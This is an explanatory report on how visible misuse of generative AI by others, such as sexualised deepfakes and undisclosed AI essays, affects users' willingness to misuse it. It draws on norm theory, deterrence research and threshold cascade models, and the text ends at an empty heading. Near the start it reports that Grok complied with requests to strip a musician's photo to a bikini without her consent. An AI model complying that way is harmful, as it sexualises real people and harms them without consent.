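# How visible misuse by others shapes users' willingness to misuse AI tools

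## What counts as misuse, visibility and a norm

People use generative AI tools, which produce text, images, sound or video on request, for ordinary work and sometimes to deceive or harm. Other users see some of this harmful use, which might make them more willing to do the same or put them off. Psychologists and economists have studied similar questions about social influence for decades, including in research on littering and traffic lights. Direct evidence about AI tools is recent and limited.

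On New Year's Eve 2025, a musician in Rio de Janeiro posted a photo on the social media platform X of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day, users were asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to strip her down to a bikini in the photo, and Grok complied. As Reuters reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), the pictures circulated on the platform, and when she protested there, "a flood of copycats" asked for more explicit ones. A user who has never asked for such an image could scroll past all this and see in a few seconds that the request is short, that it works, that other people make it, and that nobody seems to have been punished for it. He would also see a woman objecting. The question is whether seeing all this makes him more likely to try it on a photo of someone he knows, makes him less likely to, or changes nothing.

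Calling the people who piled on "copycats" assumes that they were imitating earlier requests, which the events don't establish. Some may have got the idea from those requests, but others may have used "nudifier" websites for years or wanted to punish her for complaining.

### Two forms of misuse

Misuse here means using an AI tool to harm or deceive someone, or in a way that breaks a rule that binds the user. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, which covers deliberate use that may later cause harm and attacks on the AI systems themselves. It leaves out accidents, such as a chatbot making up a fact. That exclusion suits a study of influence, since users don't imitate malfunctions. But a definition based on harm fits cheating badly, because a student who hands in a chatbot's essay deceives a teacher and breaks a rule, yet it is hard to say who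 is harmed.

Most of the relevant research concerns one of two forms of misuse. The first is harm to a person, and its main example is the sexual deepfake, a sexual image of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Marchal and colleagues put these images in a separate category, partly because policies generally prohibit making them, regardless of how they are used.

The second form is rule-breaking for gain, especially submitting undisclosed AI work. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents exam boards in the UK, defines misuse as submitting work that is not the student's own without properly acknowledging the AI tool. This includes copying whole responses and providing a deliberately misleading bibliography. Penalties can be as severe as a ban of several years from taking qualifications. Properly referenced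 use can be acceptable, so the same AI output may be misuse by one student and not by another, although students earn no marks for the parts they did not do themselves.

Findings about cheating with chatbots can't be assumed to apply to sexual deepfakes, or the reverse. A student who believes that half the class has a chatbot writing its coursework may fear falling behind, but no one falls behind by refusing to make a fake nude of a stranger. Students who cheat usually hide it, while people who make deepfakes may want an audience. A deepfake also has a victim whom onlookers can see.

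The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes other kinds of misuse, including fraud with cloned voices, identity theft and blackmail. Other users seldom see these crimes because scammers have good reason to hide them.

It is not always clear whether a use of AI counts as misuse. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) lists using ChatGPT as an essay co-writer among the grey areas where people can interpret a rule to their own advantage. In a grey area, classmates' behaviour may change what a student thinks the rule is, as well as whether the student follows it. Plenty of AI use also breaks no rule and deceives nobody. An experiment showing that people use a chatbot more when their peers do therefore measures the spread of a tool, and it takes a separate argument to conclude that misuse spreads too.

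### How misuse becomes visible

Visible misuse is misuse that people other than the user and the victim can see, or that they learn of from peers or the news. What people learn depends on the source. A public post on X can show the request, the resulting picture and bystanders' reactions together, though the people involved are usually strangers. A student who glances at a friend's screen in the library sees who is misusing the tool and how, but not whether the teacher later notices. A friend's account of last night's essay is less reliable, because the friend can boast or leave out the bad mark. News reports tend to reach people who would never have encountered the misuse themselves, and they often include its consequences. A statistic about the share of students who submit AI-written work shows how common the practice is, but not who does it or how.

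*Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016) names three sources from which people work out what is typical or desirable: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. Posts, screens and most talk belong to the first, statistics belong to the second, and news can belong to any of the three. Institutional signals are easy to overlook because they include inaction. A platform that leaves an altered photo up for a week gives its users some information about what it tolerates, whatever its written policy.

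People also question such information. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, describe norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they observe. Their example is a hotel guest who reads that other guests reuse their towels, then notices whether used towels are piling up on the housekeeping cart and perhaps asks a colleague. It also matters who the others are, because each person has a reference group, the people whose opinions and behaviour they use as a guide. One admired classmate might influence a first-year student more than a hundred anonymous accounts.

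People, including researchers, see a skewed sample of misuse. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, and they warn that covert operations and less noticeable harms are probably missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reported incidents are rising, while systematic data on how often AI-enabled crimes occur remain limited. Reports are therefore a poor measure of uptake, meaning the number of people who misuse a tool, or the amount of misuse, over a given time. An increase in reports could reflect more misuse or more attention from journalists.

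### What others do and what others approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do, and it influences them because they assume that what everyone does probably works. An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of, and it influences them through the prospect of praise or blame.

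The two kinds of norm often agree, which is why people confuse them. They conflict in a car park covered in litter, where everyone knows that one shouldn't drop rubbish but can see that plenty of people do. The same could happen with AI in a seminar group where nearly all members believe that the others let a chatbot write their summaries and that the others would call it cheating. Cialdini and colleagues argued that in such a conflict people follow whichever norm has their attention at the time. If they are right, the same altered photo could make viewers more willing to misuse AI if they notice the twenty similar requests below it, and less willing if they notice the angry replies.

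Since both norms are beliefs about other people, researchers have to measure them separately. Molleman and colleagues did so with a computer task in which participants steer a circle past a traffic light and lose money for every second they wait. The stated rule is to wait for green. To measure the descriptive norm, the researchers asked a second set of people to guess how many out of 100 earlier participants had moved at each stage, and paid a bonus for guesses within five percentage points of the truth. To measure the injunctive norm, they asked how socially appropriate each move was, on a four-point scale, and paid a bonus when the rating matched that of another rater chosen at random. The second bonus rewards people for reporting what they think others consider appropriate, which may differ from what they consider appropriate themselves.

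### Willingness, the first time and the tenth time

Willingness, as distinct from actual misuse, is how ready a person says or shows they are to misuse a tool. The man scrolling past the musician's photo might end the day more willing but never type the request. Questionnaires mostly measure stated willingness, which is easy to express and which people may understate when they expect disapproval.

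A person's first misuse of an AI tool and their repeated misuse probably have different causes. Someone who has never misused one may not know how, or may not believe it is safe, and can pick up both the method and the belief by watching others. The number of others a person must see before joining in, called their threshold, probably varies widely. Someone who has misused a tool ten times already knows how and has gotten away with it. Seeing others do it might make that user feel less alone or more competitive, or it might make no difference.

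Totals don't show these differences. Suppose a platform counts 1,000 altered images on Monday and 3,000 on Tuesday. Two thousand newcomers may have made one image each after seeing Monday's, or fifty regular users may have made the extra images. Alternatively, people who used to pay a nudifier website may have switched to the platform's free tool, in which case uptake tripled on the platform but may hardly have changed overall.

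### Why having friends who misuse AI proves little

Suppose a survey finds that students whose friends hand in undisclosed AI work are far more likely to do it themselves. At least four explanations would fit this result, the most obvious being that friends encourage each other to do it.

One is similarity. People befriend those who resemble them, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, illustrates it with two invented students, Pat and Lee, who become close because injuries have ended running for both of them. Pat gains weight within a few months and Lee by the end of the year. To an outsider, Pat's weight gain may seem to have spread to Lee, but the injuries explain both. In the same way, two friends who are both bored could each start using AI to write their essays without one influencing the other.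 Knowing who started first wouldn't settle the question, since Pat gained weight before Lee without causing Lee's weight gain.

Shared circumstances can also make people behave alike without one influencing another. Cam and Sam, another of Ogburn's invented pairs, live in a neighbourhood where the grocery store and the gym close and fast food restaurants replace them. Classmates share deadlines, a lenient marker and often the same chatbot. On a social platform, all users may get a new image feature in the same week, so a sudden rise in misuse could come from thousands of people who each discovered the feature on their own.

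The third explanation is projection, in which people assume that their friends behave as they do. It can affect the many surveys that ask one person about both their own behaviour and their friends'. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, argued that people see their own choices as relatively common. They pointed to work by Katz and Allport from 1931 in which students who admitted to more cheating also guessed that more of their fellow students cheated. Similarly, a student who misuses AI and doesn't know what their friends do may assume they misuse it too. The survey then records the friends as misusers even if they are not. Bauman and Ennett (1996), in *On the importance of peer influence for adolescent drug use*, raised the same concern about research on teenagers and drugs. They argued that projection, together with the way teenagers choose their friends, may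 have led researchers to overestimate how much friends influence each other. Asking the friends directly removes projection but leaves similarity and shared circumstances as possible explanations.

A little notation shows where the trouble sits. Following the approach that Ogburn sets out, let $Y(1)$ be what a student would do this term if a friend had misused AI last term, and $Y(0)$ what the same student would do if the friend had not. Influence is the difference $Y(1) - Y(0)$, averaged over students. No one can observe both for the same student, so a survey compares different students, and the gap it finds is a sum:

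gap = influence on students whose friends misuse AI + the difference between the two groups that would exist anyway

In a hypothetical example, 40% of students whose friends misuse AI also misuse it, compared with 15% of other students, a gap of 25 points. If 35% of the first group would have misused AI even if their friends didn't, the friends' influence accounts for 5 of those points, and the other 20 would exist without it. The survey measures only the total gap, so it can't show how much of it is due to influence.

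*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that statistical adjustment generally cannot recover the effect of a friend's influence when unmeasured traits shape both friendship and behaviour. A friend's past behaviour reflects the friend's traits. Because friends tend to have similar traits, it also gives information about the student's own traits, which affect what the student does next. The friend's past behaviour therefore predicts the student's future behaviour even when the friend has no influence. Researchers can isolate influence only by measuring the relevant traits well enough or by making strong assumptions about how traits, friendship and behaviour are related.

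Shalizi and Thomas borrow a question parents ask, whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. A child might say yes because the friend is inspiring, because the two met through a shared love of thrills, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling down. Holding the friend back protects the child only in the first case. Similarly, hiding misuse will prevent further misuse only to the extent that seeing it was a cause.

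### What a randomised experiment adds

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants at random to see misuse or not. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equally bored, pressed for time and tolerant of cheating, so any later difference in behaviour beyond chance variation must come from what they saw. Projection can't bias the measure of exposure either, because the researchers know what each person saw and don't need to ask. In the traffic-light task, Molleman and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch an earlier player who jumped the red light, one who waited for a while and then moved early, one who waited for green, or nobody. They had recorded the earlier player's move beforehand, so that player could influence the participant but not the reverse.

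The drawback is a lack of realism. The "peer" was a coloured circle, participants could lose at most a fraction of £1 by waiting, and there was no victim. The problem is worse for sexual deepfakes, because no ethical study can invite participants to make them of real people without their consent. Researchers have to measure stated willingness or some milder behaviour instead, and then argue that the result applies to the real behaviour.

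For the question of whether seeing misuse changes behaviour, the kinds of evidence rank roughly like this, from most to least direct:

1. Randomised experiments in which people see others misuse an AI tool and then get a real chance to misuse one. These are scarce.
2. Randomised experiments one step removed, on offline rule-breaking, bad behaviour online, permitted AI use or stated willingness. They can establish influence, but over something other than AI misuse itself.
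3. Records of real misuse around a sudden change, such as a new feature or the closure of a forum. The behaviour is the right one, with real victims, but other things usually change in the same week.
4. Surveys that link people's own misuse to that of their friends, where similarity, shared circumstances and projection are all in play.
5. News reports and incident counts, which show that something happened and rarely why.

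The order depends on the question. A careful anonymous survey is more useful than any of the experiments for finding out how many students hand in undisclosed AI work.

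## Why seeing misuse might encourage or discourage it

An experiment can show that seeing misuse changes behaviour without showing why. The reason matters because it affects which countermeasures would work. Hiding the number of likes under an altered photo, for instance, would do little to deter a viewer who had learned from the photo that the tool works. There are six ways seeing misuse could make someone more willing to try it. Several may operate in the same person at once, so researchers need to know what observation would distinguish each from the others.

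### Common, and therefore acceptable

People tend to treat what is common as right. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral" and inferred each from the other. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on surveys in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. Respondents tended to see the behaviours they thought were frequent as more justified, though projection could explain some of that link.

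Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six studies with 2,671 participants. They asked for opinions of a behaviour, told participants that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and asked again. Participants who heard 80% rated the behaviour as more approved of and more moral than before. They also said they were more likely to do it themselves, though the studies did not measure whether they did. Those who heard 20% shifted the other way, but by less. The shifts were larger for behaviours involving fairness or convention than for those involving harm. A statistic about classmates who hand in chatbot essays might therefore make the practice look more acceptable, while a similar statistic about sexual deepfakes should have less effect.

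If this route matters, telling people only what percentage of users misuse AI tools should be enough to change their own willingness to do so, even with no method to copy and no audience to impress. It should also change what they call acceptable.

### Nobody seems to get caught

*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) concludes from a large body of research that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important part of deterrence. People can form that perception by watching others. *Beyond Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence* distinguishes seeing others punished from seeing them escape punishment, and links the latter to more offending.

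The number of people taking part also matters. McGloin and Thomas (2016), in *Incentives for Collective Deviance*, asked two samples of students (396 and 263 people) to imagine a chance to join in a crime, and randomly varied how many others were taking part. The larger the group, the lower the students rated the risk of punishment and several social penalties for joining in. Seeing twenty users ask for altered photos under one post could have a similar effect, because it is hard to imagine anyone pursuing all twenty. Experience may confirm the impression that punishment is unlikely. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten people in Australia who had made sexual deepfakes. None reported any legal penalty, and only one said that a victim had threatened to go to the police.

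The belief that misuse is safe is easy to confuse with the belief that others approve of it. *Interpersonal influences on offending decisions* (Montgomery, Barnum and Pogarsky, 2025) separated the two by asking 1,446 American adults to imagine driving drunk or getting into a bar fight while a friend or a stranger commented on the chance of arrest or on what people would think. Comments about arrest changed the perceived risk by about the same amount whoever made them. Comments about other people's opinions changed the expected loss of respect far more when they came from a friend. So if seeing misuse encourages it by making it look safe, a stranger's post on X should have about as much effect as a friend's story, but if it does so by suggesting that others approve, the friend's story should have more.

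### Learning that the tool can do it

Some people don't misuse a tool because it has never occurred to them that they could. A public post that shows a request and the resulting picture gives them the idea, even if their morals stay the same. One deepfake maker told Flynn and colleagues, "You just want to see what's possible." Another was surprised by how easy it was and found that "quite scary". Curiosity was especially common among interviewees aged 35 and over, one of whom said that growing up without such technology made it more tempting. Curiosity was rarely the only motive, though. All ten interviewees had shared images as well as made them, and an interest in the software doesn't explain the sharing.

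A person should need to gain this kind of knowledge only once, so the first example they see could matter a great deal and the hundredth hardly at all. People should also learn as much from a harmless demonstration as from a harmful one. If viewers who watched a man use the tool to put himself in a silly costume later misused it as often as viewers who watched him use it to undress a stranger, learning would be the most likely explanation, because the costume example gives viewers no reason to think misuse is common or safe.

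### Fear of falling behind

In a course that gives its top grade to the best 20 essays out of 100, a student who writes her own might come 18th. If five classmates ranked below her then submit undisclosed AI essays that beat hers, she drops to 23rd, although her work is as good as before. She may still think cheating is wrong and risky, but she now gets a lower grade by staying honest. Parents deciding whether to let a child use AI for schoolwork could feel a similar pressure.

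The fear of losing out to classmates who cheat should affect students competing for a limited number of top grades. It should fade if everyone who reaches a fixed standard gets the top grade, but that change in grading would not remove a belief that cheating is normal.

Flynn and colleagues suggest that some men may feel pressure to take part in sexual deepfake abuse to avoid becoming the subject of the images themselves. Only people in their own circle can exert this pressure, so a stranger's post shouldn't produce it.

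### Likes and laughs

People who see others praised for misuse may want the same praise. One man Flynn and colleagues interviewed recalled that his friends were "in awe" of his images and asked how he had made them, and that nobody told him not to send them. Another made fakes of male friends for parties and enjoyed being the centre of attention.

*AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) surveyed 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in Spain and found two clusters of motives. One was social and included seeking attention, trolling and flirting, and the other was carelessness about consequences. The clusters are based on everyone who admitted to any form of sexual abuse through technology, so they may not describe deepfake makers in particular.

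When an altered photo gets 4,000 likes, an onlooker can expect a similar reward for making one and also infer that people approve, so it is hard to tell which of the two encourages misuse. If the onlooker then makes such images in private, that would suggest they have concluded that the practice is fine, because someone who wants likes has no reason to make an image that nobody will see.

### Excuses

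People can believe that something is wrong and do it anyway if they can find an excuse. Flynn and colleagues draw on a 1957 list of such excuses by the criminologists Sykes and Matza, which includes denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt and blaming the victim. Such excuses are easier to find in a group. One interviewee belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and passed around pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend, taken from her paid subscription page. A couple of people raised concerns, but the group decided that the pictures were "fair game" because she had put them online herself. Other interviewees blamed the AI tools for making the misuse so easy.

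*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether handing a task to a machine makes people more dishonest. Participants saw a die roll in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% when they gave a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 50% when they chose the data to train it on, and about 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Rahwan says AI creates "a convenient moral distance" between people and their actions.

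That distance seems to depend on vague instructions. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A man who types a request to undress a classmate has spelled out the harm himself, so using a machine gives him little excuse. A student who asks for "help" with an essay has more room for self-deception. The experiment shows that using a machine can give people an excuse, but it did not test whether seeing others use that excuse makes people more likely to adopt it, because participants did not watch anyone else cheat.

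If seeing others misuse a tool encourages misuse by giving people an excuse, people who see a crowd do it would feel less responsible for joining in, but they wouldn't think the act was safer or more acceptable.

### Suler's six factors

All six routes depend on what an onlooker learns or hopes to gain. Being online may also loosen restraint in itself, an effect known as online disinhibition. The psychologist Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, attributed it to six factors:

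- **Dissociative anonymity:** people keep what they do online separate from the rest of their lives, and may even tell themselves that it wasn't really them.
- **Invisibility:** they can't see a frown or a shaken head, and nobody can see them, even if everyone knows everyone's name.
- **Asynchronicity:** replies come late, so a person can post something hostile and leave before anyone reacts.
- **Solipsistic introjection:** a reader gives the other person an imagined voice and face, until the exchange seems to take place inside the reader's own head.
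- **Dissociative imagination:** online life feels like a game with its own rules, which ends when the computer goes off.
- **Minimisation of status and authority:** without the dress, body language and surroundings that mark rank, people worry less about disapproval from above.

Suler wrote about email and message boards, long before chatbots could generate images. Applying the factors to AI tools takes some guesswork, and the result depends on where the user makes the request.

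| Factor | Private chatbot | Public bot account | Closed forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociative anonymity | Strong towards other users, though the company may know who holds the account | Strong under a pseudonym, weak under a real name | Strong if members use pseudonyms |
| Invisibility | Strong: no bystander reads the request | Weaker: anyone can read the request, though nobody sees the user's face | Strong towards outsiders, weaker towards members |
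| Asynchronicity | The tool answers at once, but no human reaction follows | Weaker: bystanders or the victim may object within minutes | Replies may come late, often from people who approve |
| Solipsistic introjection | Possibly strong, since the exchange is one to one | Weak, since strangers can interrupt | Possible among members who know each other only through text |
| Dissociative imagination | Strong in role-play | Weaker once a real victim replies | Strong if members treat the images as a game |
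| Minimisation of authority | Strong, although a refusal may remind the user of a rule | Weaker: journalists, police and platform staff can all look | Outside authority is distant, but moderators enforce the forum's own rules |

The theory fits private chatbots best. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and identified escapist role-play as one type of addiction. They also describe users who could get exactly what they wanted with minimal effort. These findings make dissociative imagination plausible in private chats, although they come from research on dependence rather than misuse.

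Several factors behind disinhibition are weaker on a public bot account because other people can see the requests. The users who asked the bot to digitally undress the musician from Rio did so where she could reply, and she did. Disinhibition alone therefore explains their behaviour less well than it would explain the same requests in a private chat.

Suler offered the six factors as a theory, and experimenters have since tested some of them. Suler distinguished toxic disinhibition from a benign kind, in which people confide in strangers or are unusually generous, and expected personality to affect how much each person changes. *Deep Dive into Anonymity* (Mathew, Dutt and colleagues, 2018) studied 5.1 million questions on Quora, 38.7% of them anonymous. Overall, the language of anonymous and named questions hardly differed, and people often used anonymity to ask about depression, anxiety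 and other personal matters. Quora's moderators enforce strict rules against trolling, so anonymity could have worse effects elsewhere.

### Anonymity and the norms of a group

Suler noted briefly that one online group may accept conduct that another finds antisocial. This point is central to the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE). An older theory, deindividuation, held that anonymity in a crowd makes people less aware of themselves and so less bound by social norms. According to SIDE, anonymity hides the differences between individuals, so people who already think of themselves as members of a group identify with it more strongly and follow its norms more closely.

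Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001), in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested this with 75 students in groups of three or four. The students first unscrambled sentences about either efficiency or helping others. This technique, called priming, was meant to plant a norm without their noticing. Each group then discussed by computer how an overstretched hospital should cope. Some groups saw photographs of their members on the screen, while the others remained anonymous. Only the anonymous groups proposed solutions in line with the sentences they had unscrambled. In a second study, unprimed students followed the lead of primed students, but only when they were anonymous. Discussing hospital policy differs greatly from misuse, and other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known priming effects. But Postmes and colleagues also cite a 1998 meta-analysis, a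 statistical summary of many studies, which supported SIDE far more strongly than deindividuation.

A survey in Singapore covered cheating in online games, which is closer to misuse. *Group identification as a mediator of the effect of players’ anonymity* reports that people who played with strangers more often also cheated more often. SIDE would predict this if the strangers formed a group that tolerated cheating, but it is also possible that cheats prefer to play with strangers.

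The two accounts differ on where anonymity does harm. If anonymity simply removes restraint, anonymous users should misuse AI more than named users in every community. If SIDE is right, anonymity should increase misuse in a forum whose members praise deepfakes and reduce it among illustrators who despise them. The accounts also differ on real names. Postmes and colleagues argue that being identifiable matters mainly when powerful outsiders can punish people, and that it then makes them comply without changing their minds. A real-name rule might thus stop a student from boasting where a lecturer could read it, without changing the norm among the student's friends.

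Public requests can also serve the group. Klein, Spears and Reicher argue in *Social Identity Performance* that people express a group's norms before an audience to affirm an identity or to persuade others to act. A man who tags a public bot under his own name may know who is watching and be performing for them.

### What might put people off

Seeing misuse can also make people less willing to misuse AI tools themselves, through disgust or sympathy. Someone who thought using AI to undress people in photos sounded funny may feel sick after scrolling through forty of the images. Sympathy requires viewers to see the victim as more than a picture. The man whose group had edited the ex-girlfriend's photos said, "We didn't really see her side of it." On X, the musician's protest showed her side to some of the people looking at the images. Researchers could separate the two reactions by showing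 the same post with and without the victim's reply. The reply should increase sympathy, but disgust should appear with or without it.

Seeing punishment might deter people without changing their view of the act. In the experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, participants who heard that arrest was likely generally rated the risk higher than those who heard it was unlikely. The experiment compared a warning with a reassurance, so it doesn't show how much a warning achieves compared with saying nothing. The punishment also has to seem relevant. News that an exam board has banned a cheat may worry other candidates, but it gives someone posting anonymously on X no reason to stop.

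Finally, people may avoid misuse because they dislike those they see doing it. For example, someone may want to resemble an admired classmate who submits an AI-written essay, but not the members of a hated forum who make deepfakes. If people avoid misuse to distance themselves from a group, the same act should put them off when they think disliked outsiders did it, but not when they think friends did.

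Disgust and sympathy should deter people more from making sexual deepfakes than from misusing AI for coursework. They may also make the effects of seeing misuse harder to detect. If seeing misuse makes ten people in a hundred more willing to try it and another ten less willing by the same amount, the average stays the same, and researchers who report only the average will miss both effects.

### If the pictures disappear but the tool stays

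Suppose a platform left its image tool unchanged but showed each picture, and the request for it, only to the user who asked. If audience reward encourages misuse, misuse should fall fastest among people who posted for likes, unless they post their pictures on another site. If people learn what the tool can do from others' posts, there should be fewer first-time misusers but no change among people who already know. People's estimates of how common misuse is should fall more slowly, because they remember what they saw and news reports may reinforce that impression.

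Fear of falling behind should hardly change, because students who cheat were already hiding it and their classmates rely on rumour. "Everyone was doing it" becomes a somewhat weaker excuse, but students can still blame the machine.

It is less clear what impunity predicts when the outputs are hidden. Onlookers no longer see others get away with misuse, but users who already want to misuse the tool have fewer witnesses to worry about. Suler's factors suggest that these users would misuse it more, because a public bot account becomes something like a private chatbot. SIDE predicts that strangers on the platform would have less influence, but that nothing would change in a closed forum whose members still swap pictures. Hiding the outputs also hides the angry replies, the victim's protest and any visible punishment, which would have deterred some people. Fewer people could therefore start misusing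 the tool, while regular users make more images.

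## How a few visible cases could start a cascade

Someone who starts misusing a tool after seeing others do it can in turn influence people who see them misuse it. Whether a few visible cases die out or spread widely depends partly on how strongly each case affects the people who see it, and on how many of those people were already close to misusing the tool themselves.

### A hundred people in a square

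In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people milling around a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

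If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the window still breaks, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first as a crowd of radicals and to blame a "demented troublemaker" in the second. Similarly, undisclosed AI essays could be widespread at one university and limited to a single student at another, even though the students at both are equally honest on average.

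A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for them. It can therefore reflect several reasons at once, such as a lower risk of punishment in a crowd and a growing fear of falling behind. It doesn't show what the person thinks is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys. Most didn't think their crimes were right or particularly want to commit them, but they would have lost status by holding back.

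The general rule is short. Let $r(t)$ be the share of people who have joined by round $t$, and let $F(r)$ be the share whose threshold is $r$ or lower. Then

$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$

and the process stops when $F(r) = r$, because everyone who has seen enough others has already joined.

Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 in a crowd of 100. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people end up rioting, but just above that value, nearly everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but a wider spread gives more people the low thresholds needed to start a riot.

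Chance also affects whether a cascade starts. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%, about half of them will produce one rioter or none because they lack someone with a very low threshold.

This fragility may matter less for a cascade on a large platform, where at least one of the millions of users will probably try almost anything. In the original model, people never join early on a whim. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. With thresholds at Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when people always followed their thresholds, but all of them did when people occasionally acted on a whim. Groups of 1,000 got there faster, while groups of ten remained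 unpredictable. Whims could even start a cascade in a group with too few instigators.

Large platforms also differ because a person's threshold for joining in can be a fixed number of cases rather than a percentage of the group. A student who cheats once 20% of their year group does will start after 20 others in a year group of 100, but only after 200 in a year group of 1,000. A user who asks for an altered photo after seeing 20 of them will do so whether the platform has a thousand users or a hundred million.

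### When the norm itself gives way

Granovetter's model describes what people do, and a riot can spread without anyone changing their mind about riots. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1996) used "norm cascade" to mean a rapid shift towards a new norm. He argued that social arrangements can be more fragile than they look, because they rest on norms that people may have little allegiance to. As more people openly break a norm, breaking it draws less disapproval, until people disapprove of those who still follow it. His examples include the fall of communism. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean a run of people joining in, each influenced by those who joined before, whether or not people come to disapprove of those who don't join.

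In *Growing outrage* (2019), Sunstein separates people who break a norm because they want to change it, whom he calls norm entrepreneurs, from people who just want to do as they like. Someone who asks a bot to undress a stranger may only want the picture, while someone who tells the thread that everybody does this and the victim should lighten up is trying to change the norm. He also distinguishes cascades that release wishes people were hiding from those that create new ones. A student who always quietly thought the ban on chatbots was silly needs only to learn that others agree. An anonymous survey might find that student in advance, but not one who has never considered using a chatbot to cheat.

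The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms explains why a norm can give way so suddenly. As she and Sontuoso describe it in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. Someone who loses those expectations has less reason to hold back. Some people, however, would refuse to make a sexual deepfake whatever anyone else did or thought, so visible misuse would not weaken their refusal.

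### The share people see

Granovetter's rioters can see the whole crowd, but users of an AI tool see only some of what others do with it. He considered a similar case in which friends have more influence than strangers. Suppose 48 of 100 people are rioting and a man with a threshold of 50% has not joined. He knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend influences him twice as much as a stranger. Counting each friend twice gives 63 rioters among 120 people, or 52.5%, so he joins.

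Misuse may carry extra weight because it is more noticeable. People rarely share a screenshot of a chatbot fixing a spreadsheet, but an altered photo of a stranger can travel a long way. The visibility weight, $k$, is how many times more likely onlookers are to notice an act of misuse than an act of ordinary use. If a true share $x$ of users misuse the tool, then for every $kx$ acts of misuse that onlookers notice, they notice $1 - x$ acts of ordinary use:

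perceived share = $kx / (kx + 1 - x)$

Suppose 30 of 1,000 users misuse the tool once and the other 970 use it once for something harmless. An onlooker who notices one in ten of the misusers and one in a hundred of the others ($k = 10$) sees about 3 misusers and 10 ordinary users. Misusers then appear to make up about 24% of users, although the true share is 3%.

The weight can also be below 1. Suppose 40% of a class submit undisclosed AI work but hide it, so classmates are only a quarter as likely to notice it as permitted use. The share then looks like 14%. Many students might be willing to join in if they knew the share was 40%, but they never find out. Publishing an accurate survey could then start a cascade, as a viral post does elsewhere.

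The formula assumes that onlookers take what they notice at face value, but those who realise that scandals attract attention may correct for this, at least partly. The formula also treats each act as coming from a different person. A few accounts produced much of the Grok misuse, so an onlooker who counts pictures would overestimate the number of people responsible.

### From one per cent to nearly everyone

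Suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10%. About 0.6% of people then have a threshold below zero and misuse the tool regardless of what others do. In each round, people join in if the perceived share of misusers has reached their threshold.

If misuse is no more noticeable than ordinary use ($k = 1$), the starters bring in a few others and misuse settles near 0.8%. If it is twice as noticeable, the starters look like 1.2% of users and misuse settles near 1.2%. If it is three times as noticeable, they look like 1.8% of users, which is enough to keep misuse spreading. The true share rises to 1.0%, 1.4%, 1.8%, 2.4%, 3.5% and 6.6% over six rounds. When the true share is 6.6%, it looks like 17.5%, which is close to many people's thresholds. The true share then rises to 23% in the next round and 99% in the one after.

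When the weight is below about 2.3, misuse stalls at under 2% of users. Above that, almost everyone joins, even though users' thresholds are the same. When a platform acts also matters. Cutting the weight from 3 to 1 would stop the growth if 6.6% of users were misusing the tools, but not one round later, when 23% were.

The thresholds and weights in this illustration are made up, and real users don't take turns. It shows only that a modest difference in visibility can have an enormous effect when people's thresholds happen to be distributed in certain ways.

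### Tipping points in the laboratory

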